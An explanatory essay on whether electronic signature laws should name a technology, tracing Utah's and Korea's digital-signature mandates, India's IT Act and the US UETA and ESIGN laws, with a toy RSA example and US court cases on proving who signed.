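# Technology neutrality in electronic signature law and its lessons for AI safety rules

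## What is an electronic signature, and what does it mean for a law to be technology-neutral?

An electronic signature is any electronic data that a person uses to sign something, such as a name typed under an email, a scanned image of a handwritten signature, a PIN or a long cryptographic code. Many countries have laws that give such signatures legal force, and since Utah passed its law in 1995, legislators have disagreed about whether these laws should name the technology. Supporters of technology neutrality say a law should set aims or effects without requiring or favouring a particular technology. Opponents say a law that names no technology leaves people unsure whether their contracts will stand. People writing AI safety rules now face a similar choice between specifying a method and specifying only the result they want.

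### What a signature does in law

A signature on paper serves several functions, and an electronic substitute may serve only some of them. *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), a study by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for countries to copy, lists three main functions. A signature identifies the signer, gives certainty that this person was personally involved in the signing, and associates the person with the content of the document. According to Reed's *What is a Signature?* (2000), English courts similarly look for evidence of the signer's identity, intention to sign, and adoption of the text.

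Intention is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Selby v. Selby* a mother closed a letter with the words "believe me the most affectionate of mothers". The words identified her, but the court held that she had not signed because they did not show that she meant to be bound. A rubber stamp can be a valid signature. In *Goodman v. J. Eban* (1954) a majority of the Court of Appeal accepted a solicitor's bill stamped with the firm's name because the solicitor had applied the stamp to authenticate the bill. Some other legal systems are stricter. Where German law required a personally signed document, stamps and faxed signatures did not qualify.

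Most contracts need no signature. The doubt in the 1990s was about the minority that a statute required to be signed or in writing. Many of these rules descend from the English Statute of Frauds of 1677. The American version makes a contract for goods worth $500 or more unenforceable without a signed writing. Such rules were written for paper, and Reed shows how poorly they fitted anything else. England's Interpretation Act of 1978 defines writing as words in "a visible form", while a computer file is a pattern of electrical or magnetic states. Some old cases also seemed to require a physical mark. In one, a testator and his witnesses traced over their existing signatures with a dry pen to approve changes to a will, and the court rejected this.

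Trading partners could agree by contract to accept electronic signatures, but the contract did not bind third parties and could not validate a transaction that the law made void for lacking the required form.

Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, questioned whether existing law was much of an obstacle to electronic signatures, and distinguished two kinds of dispute. In the first, the signer admits signing but argues that the statute does not recognise the form. In the second, the supposed signer says that somebody forged the signature or altered the text. A legislator can settle the argument about form with a single rule, as UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce did in 1996 by providing that nobody may deny information legal effect solely because it is electronic. The draft consolidated text that UNCITRAL (2026) circulated in May keeps that rule. Disputes about forgery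 are harder to settle because they depend on evidence, and the quality of that evidence depends on the technology.

Slaw's *Electronic Signatures Revisited (But Why?)*, a column by a Canadian lawyer, recounts that the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded around 2000, and again in 2018, that electronic signatures were valid without any legislation. Even so, many commercial solicitors hesitated to use them for large transactions.

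### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a kind of electronic signature that the signer makes with a secret cryptographic key and anyone can check with a matching public key. People often confuse the two terms. Mason and Bromby (2012), in *Response to Digital Agenda for Europe*, warned that Europeans outside the UK who say "electronic signatures" mean digital ones. The confusion has affected legislation. Aalberts and van der Hof (1999), in *Digital Signature Blindness*, a Dutch study of the early laws, mention a Belgian draft that some people wanted to extend to let companies sign documents, arguing that companies own websites and websites use digital signatures.

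Suppose Ann owes Ben money and their whole contract reads "Ann pays Ben $450". The steps below use the arithmetic of RSA, one of the best-known signature methods, but with numbers far too small to be secure.

1. **Keys.** Ann's software generates a key pair. The public key is the pair of numbers 17 and 3233, and the private key is 2753, used with the same 3233. Ann keeps 2753 to herself.

2. **Certificate.** The key pair does not carry a reliable name. As Lupton (1999), in *The Digital Signature*, pointed out, anyone can download the software and create keys for "Joe C. Smith". Ann therefore goes to a certificate authority, a body that issues certificates stating whose public key is whose. She shows her passport and signs a test message, which proves that she holds the private key without revealing it. The authority then issues a certificate containing her name, her public key and an expiry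 date, and signs the certificate with its own private key.

3. **Hash.** Public-key arithmetic is slow, so Ann's software signs a short number computed from the text, called a hash. Scoville describes a crude one: add up the standard character codes of the text and keep the last three digits. For Ann's contract the sum is 1292 and the hash is 292.

4. **Signing.** The software raises 292 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 2393. That number is the signature. Ann sends Ben the contract, the signature and her certificate.

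5. **Checking the certificate.** Ben's software uses the authority's public key to check the signature on the certificate. It also checks that the certificate has not expired and does not appear on the authority's revocation list, a published record of certificates cancelled early, for example after a theft of the private key. A higher authority may in turn vouch for this one, and the chain ends with an authority that people simply trust.

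6. **Verification.** Ben's software computes the hash of the text it received, 292. It then raises the signature, 2393, to the power 17, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder. The answer is 292 again, so the signature matches.

If Ben had changed $450 to $950, the hash would have come out as 297 and the check would have failed. If he had changed it to $540, the crude hash would still have been 292 and the forgery would have passed. Practical hash functions are designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. The keys must also be much longer. Anybody can work out that 3233 is 61 times 53 and use that to calculate Ann's private key, so the modulus in a working RSA key has hundreds of digits.

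This system of certificates, issuers and checks is called public-key infrastructure, or PKI. Signing does not hide anything, so Ann's contract is sent as readable text. Lupton wrote that a digital signature conceals the contents of a message, but that is encryption, a separate step.

### What the check proves

A successful check is strong evidence that somebody used the private key matching the certificate, and that the text has not changed since. It does not show that Ann used the key. She may store it on her computer or a smart card, and anyone who gets hold of either can sign in her name. Reed compared the digital signature to a rubber stamp because the person relying on it may need other evidence that the owner authorised its use.

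The arithmetic also doesn't show that Ann read the contract. Aalberts and van der Hof note that the holder of a key can sign a document without looking at it, and that some protocols deliberately let a person sign without knowing the contents. They thought "digital seal" or "digital envelope" would have been a better name for the technique. Companies also use it to authenticate servers and software, where nobody is agreeing to anything. The time of signing is also uncertain unless an independent service supplies a timestamp, which matters if a thief may have used the key before its owner cancelled the certificate.

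The cryptography ties a key to a text much more firmly than ink ties a signature to one. Identifying the signer as Ann still depends on the authority's passport check and on how carefully she guards her key. Her intention has to be proved by ordinary evidence, as it was with the rubber stamp.

### Three meanings of technology neutrality

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that advocates of technology neutrality use the term "in a number of divergent senses" and asked whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. Three of these senses matter for signatures.

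One sense of technology neutrality is that the law should regulate effects, not the means of achieving them. A statute neutral in this sense might require that a signature identify the signer, without mentioning cryptographic keys or pens. Another is that the law should not favour one product or technique over its rivals. UNCITRAL (2001) says its Model Law on Electronic Signatures "avoids favouring the use of any specific technology or process". A third is that the law should survive technical change without amendment.

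Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, gave most weight to durability and saw a conflict between it and legal certainty, which is how well people can know in advance what legal effect an act will have. In his view, a law should be abstract enough about technology to last but specific enough that people can tell what it requires. The right level of abstraction depends on the law's purpose, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room courts have to interpret the law. One way he suggested to ease the conflict is multi-level legislation, which can put lasting principles in one instrument and technical detail in another that is easier to change.

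A law can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. New Zealand's Contract and Commercial Law Act of 2017 presumes that an electronic signature is reliable enough if the means of creating it is linked to the signer alone and under the signer's sole control, and if any later alteration is detectable. The text names no technology, and it would still apply if signers switched from RSA to another algorithm. But a typed name or a scanned image cannot make every alteration detectable, as a hash does. Even electronic pens that record the speed and rhythm of a person's handwriting meet this condition only by using cryptography. Reed explains that the software computes a number from the document and encrypts it together with the pen data. In 1999 Aalberts and van der Hof examined very similar wording in the EU's new Directive on electronic signatures and concluded that, for the time being,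 only digital signatures would obtain the Directive's higher status.

People who want the law to encourage secure methods may see that as the law's purpose rather than a defect. Aalberts and van der Hof preferred open laws, mainly because the market was moving so quickly. Banks and software firms were then promoting several rival ways of paying online, some based on digital signatures and some on simple codes, and a law written around any one of them would have favored it early. Aalberts and van der Hof also reported the opposing complaint that neutrality is a political buzzword and that talk of it may weaken support for a proven, available technology.

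### Prescriptive, performance and management rules

Whether a law is technology-neutral depends on the kind of rules it contains. A prescriptive rule specifies the method or product to be used. Armenia's 2004 statute, for example, defines an electronic digital signature by its use of cryptography. A performance rule specifies the result and leaves the method open. Australia's Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 accepts any method that identifies the person and indicates their intention, provided that the method is as reliable as the purpose requires or demonstrably did both of those things. In court, the second condition stops people who plainly signed from avoiding the legal effect of their signature by arguing that the method was weak.

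A management rule requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. Certificate authorities already write a similar document, a "certification practice statement" that describes how they work. A law requiring them to write and follow one would be a management rule. It would be technology-neutral, but it would not guarantee any particular result.

*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) describes a practical drawback of performance rules. A small company can easily understand an order to install a certain component, but if a rule only requires a certain result, the company may not know which technology will achieve it. Some regulations address this by giving examples of technologies that qualify.

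The presumption of conformity, which the EU uses widely in product law, is a formal middle course that builds on such examples. The law sets the requirement, a standards body writes a technical standard, and a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law unless somebody shows otherwise. A firm may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough. New Zealand's presumption works in a similar way, but its conditions are in the statute itself, and the Act expressly lets anyone prove by other means that a signature is reliable or that it is not.

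How open the middle course is in practice depends on how people behave. In discussing laws that name a technology, UNCITRAL warned that once reliability rests on one approved method, all others become suspect, and so does the approved method when someone uses it under slightly different conditions. A presumption probably has a similar but weaker effect, because a cautious lawyer will see little reason for a client to take on the burden of proof when a safer method is available.

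### Three models of signature law

Legislators have combined these elements in three main ways, commonly known by UNCITRAL's labels. A technology-specific law gives the legal status of a handwritten signature to only one named technology, in practice the digital signature backed by certificates. Utah and South Korea began with laws of this kind. Such laws often also specify who may issue certificates, through licensing or a state monopoly. Because legislators decide which method is reliable before anyone signs, only people who use that method can be sure of the legal status of their signatures.

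A minimalist law accepts any method that performs the functions of a signature. Australia's Act and the main American statutes are minimalist. If a dispute arises, a court decides afterwards whether the method was adequate, based on factors such as the value of the transaction, the custom of the trade and the cost of better methods. This leaves the parties uncertain whether a court would accept their method, but lets them choose something as cheap as a typed name when little is at stake.

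The two-tier model, also called two-pronged or hybrid, accepts every signing method in principle but gives one class a stronger legal status, usually a presumption that the named person signed and that the text is unaltered. *Electronic signatures and trust services*, part of a United Nations guide to digital trade law, notes that this class usually consists of digital signatures certified by a recognised authority. The EU adopted the model in its 1999 Directive, which gave the stronger class the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

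## What happened where the law chose the technology?

Between 1995 and 2000, Utah, South Korea and India wrote digital signatures into law, and legislators in all three later backed away from that choice. Hardly anyone in Utah used the signatures its law described, but millions of Koreans used theirs for two decades, largely because banks and government offices required them online.

### Utah writes the first law

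Utah's Digital Signature Act became law on 9 March 1995. A state committee drafted it with help from a committee of the American Bar Association. *Legislating Market Winners* (Biddle, 1997) summarises the supporters' case before rejecting it. Supporters argued that strangers on the internet cannot tell who they are dealing with. Certificate authorities could vouch for them, but nobody would open one while its liability was uncertain and potentially immense. Supporters concluded that the legislature should settle everyone's rights and liabilities first, and that the industry would follow.

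A certificate authority could operate in Utah without a licence, but only a licensed one could give its customers the Act's benefits. To get a licence, a firm needed a bond or letter of credit, staff who knew the Act, a reasonably secure computer system and a yearly outside audit. The 1995 text restricted licences to Utah lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and some public bodies, but the legislature dropped this limit in 1996. The Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, a state agency, was to be the top-level authority and certify the private ones.

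Biddle (1996) explains in *Misplaced Priorities* that under Utah's Act, a digital signature met any legal requirement for a signature if it matched a valid certificate from a licensed authority, the signer meant to sign, and the recipient had no reason to know of a problem with the key. More importantly, once the signature matched, a Utah court had to presume that the person named in the certificate had made it and had intended to sign. The legislature added these presumptions because the arithmetic cannot prove either fact.

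Lawyers usually class the Act as technology-specific, which is fair in that only one technique earned the presumptions. But the Act did not invalidate any other kind of signature. According to the drafters' commentary, any mark made with the intention of authenticating a document could still be a signature under ordinary commercial law. A name typed under an email kept the legal effect it had before, so Utah's approach was closer to the two-tier model than its reputation suggests.

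The legislature chose public-key cryptography and also endorsed X.509, an international standard for the format of certificates. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* sets out the objections. Critics thought that X.509's worldwide hierarchy of authorities would never work and that its certificates often revealed more about a person than a transaction needed. Other designers produced rival formats, and it was unclear whether laws like Utah's could accommodate them. A few companies also owned the patents on public-key cryptography, so the law tied electronic commerce to their interests.

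### Who pays for a stolen key

The Act required a key holder to take reasonable care of the private key but did not define reasonable care. Biddle adapted an example from the drafters' commentary to show what this could mean. Susan keeps her key on a floppy disk. Irving, a hacker, copies the key with a virus, uses it to sign an electronic cheque for $10,000 on her account, and disappears.

Susan now has to go to court and overcome the presumption that she signed. The Act gave digitally signed documents the same status as notarised ones, so her evidence must be "clear and convincing", not just slightly better than the other side's. She must show both that she did not sign and that she was not careless in catching a virus. If she fails, she bears the whole loss.

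If Irving had stolen her credit card, federal law would have limited her loss to $50. Biddle thought that a similar federal rule on electronic bank transfers would override the Utah Act in this example, because Irving took the money from a bank account. But if he had used the key to sign a contract in her name, that protection would not have applied and her liability would have been unlimited. FindLaw quotes a commentator who warned that a grandmother who chooses a poor password could lose her house.

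The certificate authority was much better protected. If it had followed the Act's checklist, it owed nothing for a forged signature. If it had made a mistake in issuing the certificate, it owed no more than the limit stated in the certificate, and nothing for lost profits. Biddle expected any rational owner to run the business through a company with few assets beyond the required bond. If a thief stole the authority's private key and issued false certificates in other people's names, all the victims would have to share that bond.

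The drafters had a reasonable defence of this arrangement. They argued that nobody can stop a stranger from forging an ink signature, whereas a key holder can nearly always prevent a digital forgery by keeping the key safe. They also argued that if she could never lose more than $50, she might be careless, or might even commit the fraud herself. Biddle accepted that this could justify treating key holders somewhat differently from card holders, but replied that key holders could not control much of the risk. In September 1995 two Berkeley graduate students had found a flaw in the encryption of Netscape's browser that let them read supposedly secure messages within seconds.

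Biddle also had some evidence on how liability affects behaviour. American law made businesses pay for calls that hackers placed through their switchboards, but capped a customer's loss from a stolen calling card at $50, and the phone company bore the rest. The regional phone companies directed their prevention efforts "almost exclusively" at calling card fraud, which was only 12 to 15 percent of phone fraud. This partly supports the drafters, since it suggests that key holders who pay for theft will be careful. But it also suggests that certificate authorities and software makers, who mostly would not pay, would do too little to prevent it.

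Biddle proposed clear written guidelines for key holders, an arbitrator who could divide losses according to fault, and a cap of perhaps $1,000 on careless consumers' losses. None of these changes required a different technology, so Utah could have adopted the cap without altering its provisions on cryptography.

### An unused law

Other legislators began copying the Act before anyone had used it. By April 1996 at least nine American states had passed or considered digital signature bills, and five of them had bills modelled directly on Utah's. Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World* listed Chile and Germany among the governments drawing on it. Many states mistook the Act for the model law of the bar association, whose committee never agreed on one. One member told Biddle that most of the committee thought such legislation unnecessary.

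Utah officials expected a busy market. George Danielson, the state's digital signature coordinator, told Government Technology that large national banks would sell expensive certificates for high-risk transactions, while a local body shop might sell a key good for $250. But the state did not activate a licensed authority until 19 November 1997, more than two and a half years after the Act became law (Jueneman, *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust*, 1997). The licensee was a subsidiary of Zions First National, a Salt Lake City bank. The deal to build the state's infrastructure was also small, at close to $50,000 (Nextgov, *CertCo Leverages Utah Digital Signature Deal*, 1997).

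Three weeks before that licence, the subsidiary's president testified to a Senate subcommittee. By then 36 states had passed or were considering laws. In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. J. Scott Lowry*, Lowry (1997) divided these into "thick" laws, which tried to design an infrastructure and apportion liability, and "thin" laws, which only recognised electronic documents and signatures. Although his company had been formed to provide Utah's service, he asked Congress not to copy Utah's approach and recommended a thin federal law that would leave commercial parties free to divide the risk by contract. He also wanted banks exempted from the new state laws, so he had an interest in the outcome.

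Digital signatures on contracts did no better elsewhere in the country. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, thought that a trivially small number of internet contracts relied on digital signature certificates, and possibly none outside pilot projects. She cited a report that VeriSign, a leading seller of certificates, had installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers since 1998, but only about 345 for clients.

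The same cryptography was thriving in the encrypted connections between browsers and websites, where users sign nothing and need not notice it. It failed as a signature because people did not need it for that. Online shops could rely on credit cards, with their address checks and fraud-detection software. Companies that traded regularly could agree in advance how to identify each other. Nobody had found a profitable way to guarantee the contents of certificates to strangers. Winn concluded that the market had "consigned to the margins" laws like Utah's.

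The choice of technology probably did not cause the failure, since Winn's figures cover states with thick laws, thin laws and no laws. Biddle feared that legislators would impose one view of electronic commerce on a young market, and argued that they should only remove specific legal barriers. Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a law need not pick a winner if private parties can contract out of its rules. Utah's experience supports Melling on this narrow point, because the Act was voluntary and rival methods developed freely. It also suggests that the Act had little value, because legal certainty about a product does not help if few people want it.

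The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) changed "shall" to "may", so the state Division no longer had to be a certificate authority. The bill also tightened the rules for private authorities, removing an audit exemption for very small ones, such as those that had issued fewer than six certificates in a year. That same year, Utah adopted a separate law that defined electronic signatures without naming a technology, and Congress passed a technology-neutral federal act.

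The Digital Signature Act lasted another six years. *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), a post on the technologist Phil Windley's blog, welcomed a state senator's plan to repeal it because nobody was using it. The post suggested that Utah instead issue a digital signature with every driver's licence, which would at least have given people keys. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed the whole Act in 2006 and removed references to it from other statutes. The National Notary Association attributed the Act's downfall to its commitment to one technology, which conflicted with the neutral laws of 2000, and to PKI's failure to catch on in the state. After the repeal, Utah notaries could still use digital signatures, as they could other electronic signatures.

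### Korea makes the certificate compulsory

Korea's Digital Signature Act dates from 1999, when the government was building broadband networks and moving public services online. *The Pitfalls of the Certificate-Based User Authentication Scheme on Korean Public Websites* (Park, 2023) describes its effects. The ministry in charge licensed six authorities to issue "accredited digital certificates", but they did not really compete because each had its own line of business. KFTC, the bank-owned clearing institute, issued certificates for internet banking from 2002, and KOSCOM issued them for stock trading from 2003.

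The statute alone did not require anyone to use a certificate. After a 2001 amendment, it gave accredited signatures the legal force of a handwritten signature or seal and left private parties free to agree on the effect of other kinds. In 2006 the Financial Supervisory Service, the financial regulator, required accredited certificates for electronic financial transactions. Public websites required them too, for instance from people who needed a birth certificate or a visa renewal.

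Park's figures for Korea show how widely the system spread and how uniform the country's computers were during that time. The certificate column gives the cumulative number of certificates issued.

| Year | Accredited certificates (millions) | People online | Internet Explorer's share of desktop browsers | Windows' share of desktop computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11 | 74% | above 99% | almost 100% |
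| 2010 | 24 | 84% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 2015 | 34 | 90% | 68% | 96% |
| 2020 | 47 | 97% | 13% | 90% |

The browser problem began with a sensible workaround for weak encryption. In most countries the browser encrypts the connection and checks the bank's certificate, and the customer then enters a password. When Korean banking went online, the browsers available there did not support 128-bit encryption, the strength Korea wanted. American export rules were one reason software sold abroad had weak encryption. Korean developers therefore wrote add-on programs using ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked mostly with Internet Explorer on Windows.

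When a customer logged in, the add-on read her certificate and private key from a folder on her disk, and she typed a password to unlock the key. The add-on then sent the bank her certificate, a digital signature and a session key that only the bank could decrypt. Microsoft's browser offered 128-bit encryption worldwide from 2000. This removed the original reason for the add-ons, but Korean websites kept them.

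A typical site required about five of these programs, for tasks such as blocking software that records keystrokes, scanning for viruses and collecting information about the user's device. Some slowed the computer badly, and two sites might require incompatible versions of the same program. Users typed passwords on an on-screen keyboard with the keys in random order, which blind people could hardly use. Five mistakes in a row locked the account. Korean Air required a certificate for flights departing from Korea but accepted an ordinary password over the browser's own encryption for flights departing from countries such as Japan.

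Customers probably did not get better security in return. ActiveX programs could alter Windows itself, and people who had to approve repeated downloads got used to clicking "Yes" without reading. The certificate and key were ordinary files that anyone could copy along with the folder. Korea's internet security agency, KISA, counted about 9,000 stolen certificates in 2013, 42,000 in 2014, 23,000 in 2015, 7,000 in 2016 and 46,000 in 2020. The 2020 thefts, roughly one for every thousand certificates issued, came when the government had already been removing ActiveX for two years. This suggests that the copyable files were at least as much of a weakness as the add-ons.

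In 2007 a nonprofit called Open Web sued KFTC for refusing to support Firefox, relying on a provision of the Digital Signature Act that forbade discrimination between subscribers. The Supreme Court ruled against Open Web in 2009, holding that the refusal was lawful because Firefox users were less than 1% of the total. This reasoning looks circular, since few Koreans could use Firefox for banking and therefore few used it. In the United States, Firefox had 28% of the browser market in 2010.

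Korean officials tried to loosen the rules. From 2009 public websites were supposed to work with at least three browsers, and in 2010 the financial regulator allowed other ways of identifying customers. Yet in 2012, 84% of 200 major websites still used ActiveX. The issue only became political in 2014, through the embarrassment caused when Chinese fans of the television drama *My Love from the Star* wanted to buy the heroine's coat from Korean online shops but could not get certificates or install the add-ons. That year the legislature banned requiring people to use a particular technology in electronic finance, and in 2015 the regulator abolished the certificate requirement.

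The system remained in use after the requirement ended. Many sites replaced the ActiveX add-ons with ordinary downloadable programs that did the same job, and the number of certificates rose by another 13 million between 2015 and 2020. President Moon Jae-in's administration began a "No plug-ins" campaign in 2018 and announced in early 2021 that it had removed 99% of plug-ins from public websites. In 2020 the legislature amended the Digital Signature Act to abolish accredited certificates. The former licensed authorities now compete with private companies.

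Twenty years of separate development had also left Korea behind in web security. In 2020, 48% of 1,210 public websites still used unencrypted connections. None of the six licensed authorities was on the browsers' lists of trusted issuers, so public websites had to get certificates from foreign companies. Even KISA, which had headed the Korean hierarchy, used a certificate from the American firm DigiCert.

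### Did the mandate help Korea?

Park, a harsh critic of this system, still credits it with spreading online services early. There is a good case for that view. Nearly everyone had the same browser, operating system and kind of certificate, so a bank or ministry could build one service and expect it to work for almost the whole country. Korea rose from 15th place in the United Nations e-government ranking in 2001 to first place from 2010 to 2014. In 2020, 89% of citizens used online public services and 98% of them were satisfied, although a third to a half of users regularly asked for easier authentication.

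It is hard to know how much of this success was due to certificates. The share of Koreans online rose from 7% in 1998 to 81% in 2008 as the government pushed broadband. In 2000, when 45% of people were already online, the authorities had issued only 30,000 certificates, so certificates spread after the internet did. There were already 11 million certificates in 2005, so the 2006 rule reinforced a practice that banks had established without it. The early licensing and common standard may well have given banks the confidence to offer services online, but the evidence that compulsion was needed is much weaker.

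Park also argues that the laws did not dictate the ActiveX lock-in, and that it happened because administrators failed to carry out the laws properly. The details partly support this. No statute mentioned ActiveX, and the authorities were supposed to give customers the necessary software. They did not, and each website chose its own add-ons, which nobody properly checked for quality.

But this places too little blame on the 2006 rule. It required a certificate stored in a folder outside the browser, and by Park's description a website needed an extra program to use it, which is why new downloads replaced ActiveX. The regulator also imposed the rule six years after browsers had caught up on encryption, when passwords over a secure connection were already available and widely used abroad.

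### India's single method

India's Information Technology Act of 2000 was on paper the most restrictive of the three. Section 3 let people authenticate electronic records with a digital signature, which it defined as using a key pair and a hash function. Section 5 gave only this kind of signature the force of a handwritten one where another law required signing. Only licensed authorities could issue the certificates. Rules made the same year listed two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, both of which cryptographers have since broken.

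India's parliament amended the Act in 2008, with effect from October 2009. A new section 3A allows other electronic signatures if they are reliable and appear in a schedule to the Act, which the government can change by notification. "Reliable" means much the same here as in New Zealand's presumption.

This openness is modest, because a method has to be both reliable and on the government's list. The first addition, in 2015, lets a signer prove her identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, after which a service generates a key and signs for her. This was more convenient because she no longer had to carry a key on a device, but technically it was still a digital signature.

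### Naming, licensing and liability

Of the three causes, the liability rules are the easiest to separate from the choice of technology. Utah protected certificate authorities and left the key holder to prove her innocence. Korean certificate authorities and website owners could likewise use the law on electronic finance to disclaim losses from stolen certificates, so customers were likely to bear them. This was especially unfair because a thief with someone's account details, four-digit password and bank code card could obtain a new certificate in the victim's name, even if she had guarded her key perfectly. A legislature could write an equally bad rule for passwords, or a good one for digital signatures like the one American law already had for payment cards.

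Limited competition explains much of the poor quality in Korea. A bank customer could not switch to a certificate authority with better software, and KFTC had no commercial reason to support Firefox. Licensing does not always have this effect. Utah opened its licences to all kinds of firms in 1996, but few people wanted the product. The Korean licences were valuable because a regulator made the certificates compulsory and the authorities had divided up the sectors.

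The harm from naming a method in law depended on whether the law favored that method or required it. Utah gave a legal advantage to those who chose digital signatures, and the harm was mostly wasted legislative effort. In India, anyone who wanted to meet a signature requirement with another method had to wait for parliament to act. Korea's regulator went furthest by requiring one product, from a handful of issuers, for online banking. Korean Air's foreign departures show that a simpler method could work, but Korean banks could not lawfully test it against the certificate in Korea until 2010.

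Putting the Korean requirement in a regulation also did not help much, although Koops recommended that kind of instrument for technical detail because it is easier to change. The regulator took four years to allow alternatives and nine to drop the requirement. By then Korea had 34 million certificates, and its banks and ministries had built their websites around them.

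## What happened where the law left the method open?

The United States adopted two general laws, in 1999 and 2000, that give electronic signatures legal force without specifying how to make them. The federal law also limits the states' power to favour a particular technology. American companies now hire staff and arrange loans with a click or a typed name. But if someone denies signing, the company has to prove in court who did.

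### Two overlapping laws

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, finished the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. It worried that differing state rules would confuse people. By May 2021, every state except Illinois and New York had enacted a version of UETA, according to Determann's *Electronic Form Over Substance*.

State versions of UETA differed from the start. California, the first state to adopt it, excluded transactions under dozens of sections of its other statutes. It also stopped companies from putting a customer's agreement to deal electronically into an ordinary paper form contract. Towle concluded in *E-Signatures*, a 2001 survey of American law, that a franchiser with a paper contract could apparently no longer require franchisees to order stock online. In Towle's account, Congress stepped in because other states might follow California.

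Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN) in June 2000. Its main rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, resembles UNCITRAL's. Nobody may deny legal effect to a signature or contract in interstate or foreign commerce "solely because it is in electronic form". An electronic contract can still be invalid for any reason that would invalidate a paper one, such as an underage signer. UETA also provides that an electronic signature satisfies any law requiring a signature.

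Both acts define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record, or logically associates with it, intending to sign. Intent matters as much as it does for signatures on paper. In 1996 New York's highest court held that a sender's name at the top of a fax was not a signature, because the machine printed it on every page whether or not anyone meant to sign. The definition does not require a signature to identify the signer. Towle defends this with the example of a person who cannot write and signs with an X, which binds them without identifying them.

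ESIGN does not cover wills, family law, court papers or certain urgent notices, such as evictions and product recalls. It also lets private parties insist on paper, and UETA applies only if both sides have agreed, explicitly or through their conduct, to deal electronically.

Congress added one detailed procedure to protect consumers. Some laws require a company to give a consumer information in writing, such as the terms of a loan. The company may send it electronically only if it first does the following:

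1. It tells the consumer about any right to a paper copy, how to withdraw consent, what withdrawal would cost, and what hardware and software the files need.
2. It obtains her consent electronically, in a way that reasonably demonstrates that she can open the files.

If the company later changes its technology and the consumer may no longer be able to open its electronic records, it has to repeat the consent process. Similar worries led to California's amendments. Legislators there had apparently imagined a borrower without a computer who signs a paper mortgage at a bank and overlooks a clause allowing foreclosure notices by email.

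The consent test is a performance rule because it requires proof that the consumer can read the files but names no file format. A company that skips this electronic proof does not lose the contract for that reason alone. Towle still thought the procedure was probably overkill. Senator Phil Gramm compared the fears behind such rules to a debate in Congress about whether the President could safely ride in a car.

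### The limit on state laws

Section 7002 of the U.S. Code allows a state to replace ESIGN's main rules in only two ways. It can enact the official 1999 text of UETA, or it can write its own procedures if they are consistent with ESIGN and do not "require, or accord greater legal status or effect to" a specific technology or technical specification.

The limit does not apply to a state's own purchasing, so a state can require its suppliers to use digital signatures. Another section of the U.S. Code places a similar limit on federal and state agencies that interpret ESIGN, with the same exception for procurement. Agencies may also specify formats for documents filed with them. They may set performance standards for records that companies must keep, even if a standard favours some technology, but they may not require a particular type of software or hardware.

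The federal government did name methods for some of its own transactions, under a separate statute on government paperwork. In 2001 the Treasury sorted its online payments and collections by risk. High-risk ones needed a digital signature and a key stored in secure hardware, low-risk ones needed only something like a PIN, and negligible-risk ones needed nothing.

On a plain reading, section 7002 forbids the two-tier model, because a state that presumed a digital signature to be genuine, as Utah did, would give one technology greater legal effect. Nimmer disputed this reading in *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000*, and Towle agreed with him. Nimmer argued that section 7002 restricts only state laws that alter ESIGN's main rules, and that those rules decide whether an electronic signature counts as a signature, not whose it is. On this view, a state could presume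 that a digital signature came from the person named in the certificate, as long as it accepted other signatures too.

Nimmer's argument fits the ordinary principles of federal pre-emption, but on his reading the words "greater legal status" add little. The same phrase also bans laws that require a particular technology, and that ban already covers a law that recognises only one. The section also lists "authenticating" signatures among the functions for which a state may not favour a technology. Senator Abraham, one of ESIGN's chief drafters, said the wording should prevent a state from giving one technology a "leg-up", although he added that states could still certify certificate authorities.

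The repeals in Utah and Washington have since made the question less urgent. Washington's 1996 act at first recognised only digital signatures. The legislature added other electronic signatures in 1999 and made the licensing system entirely voluntary in 2011. But Determann found that the remaining definitions still made it hard to tell which signatures were valid. The state repealed the act in 2019 and adopted UETA in 2020.

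### How courts decide who signed

Scoville's distinction between disputes over form and disputes over forgery turned out to be a good guide. Federal courts settled disputes over form fairly easily. In 2005 an appeals court held that a mass email to employees could meet the "written provision" requirement of the Federal Arbitration Act. In 2013 another held that people uploading photographs to a real estate website could transfer the copyright by clicking "yes" to its terms, although the Copyright Act requires a signed writing.

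Disputes about who signed, known as attribution, are harder, and Towle called them the "Achilles heel" of electronic commerce. ESIGN does not address attribution. Under UETA, a signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The party relying on the signature may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure, such as a password, a code, encryption or a call back to the signer, worked.

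In many of the reported cases, an employee or customer sues a company, and the company asks the court to send the case to private arbitration. The company presents an arbitration agreement with an electronic signature, and the employee or customer denies signing it.

In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros.* (2014), a California employee sued over wages. The employer's records manager stated that he had signed a form, and that every employee had a unique login and password. She didn't explain how his name came to be on the form or how she knew he had put it there. The appeals court ruled against the employer, although it said the burden of proof was "not a difficult" one.

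Another California employer supplied the missing explanation in *Espejo* (2016). Orrick (2016), a law firm, reports that the employer's supplementary declaration showed that only someone with the employee's own credentials could have entered his name, and gave the date, time and internet address of the signing. The trial judge refused to consider this declaration, but the appeals court found that this was an error, according to the National Law Review.

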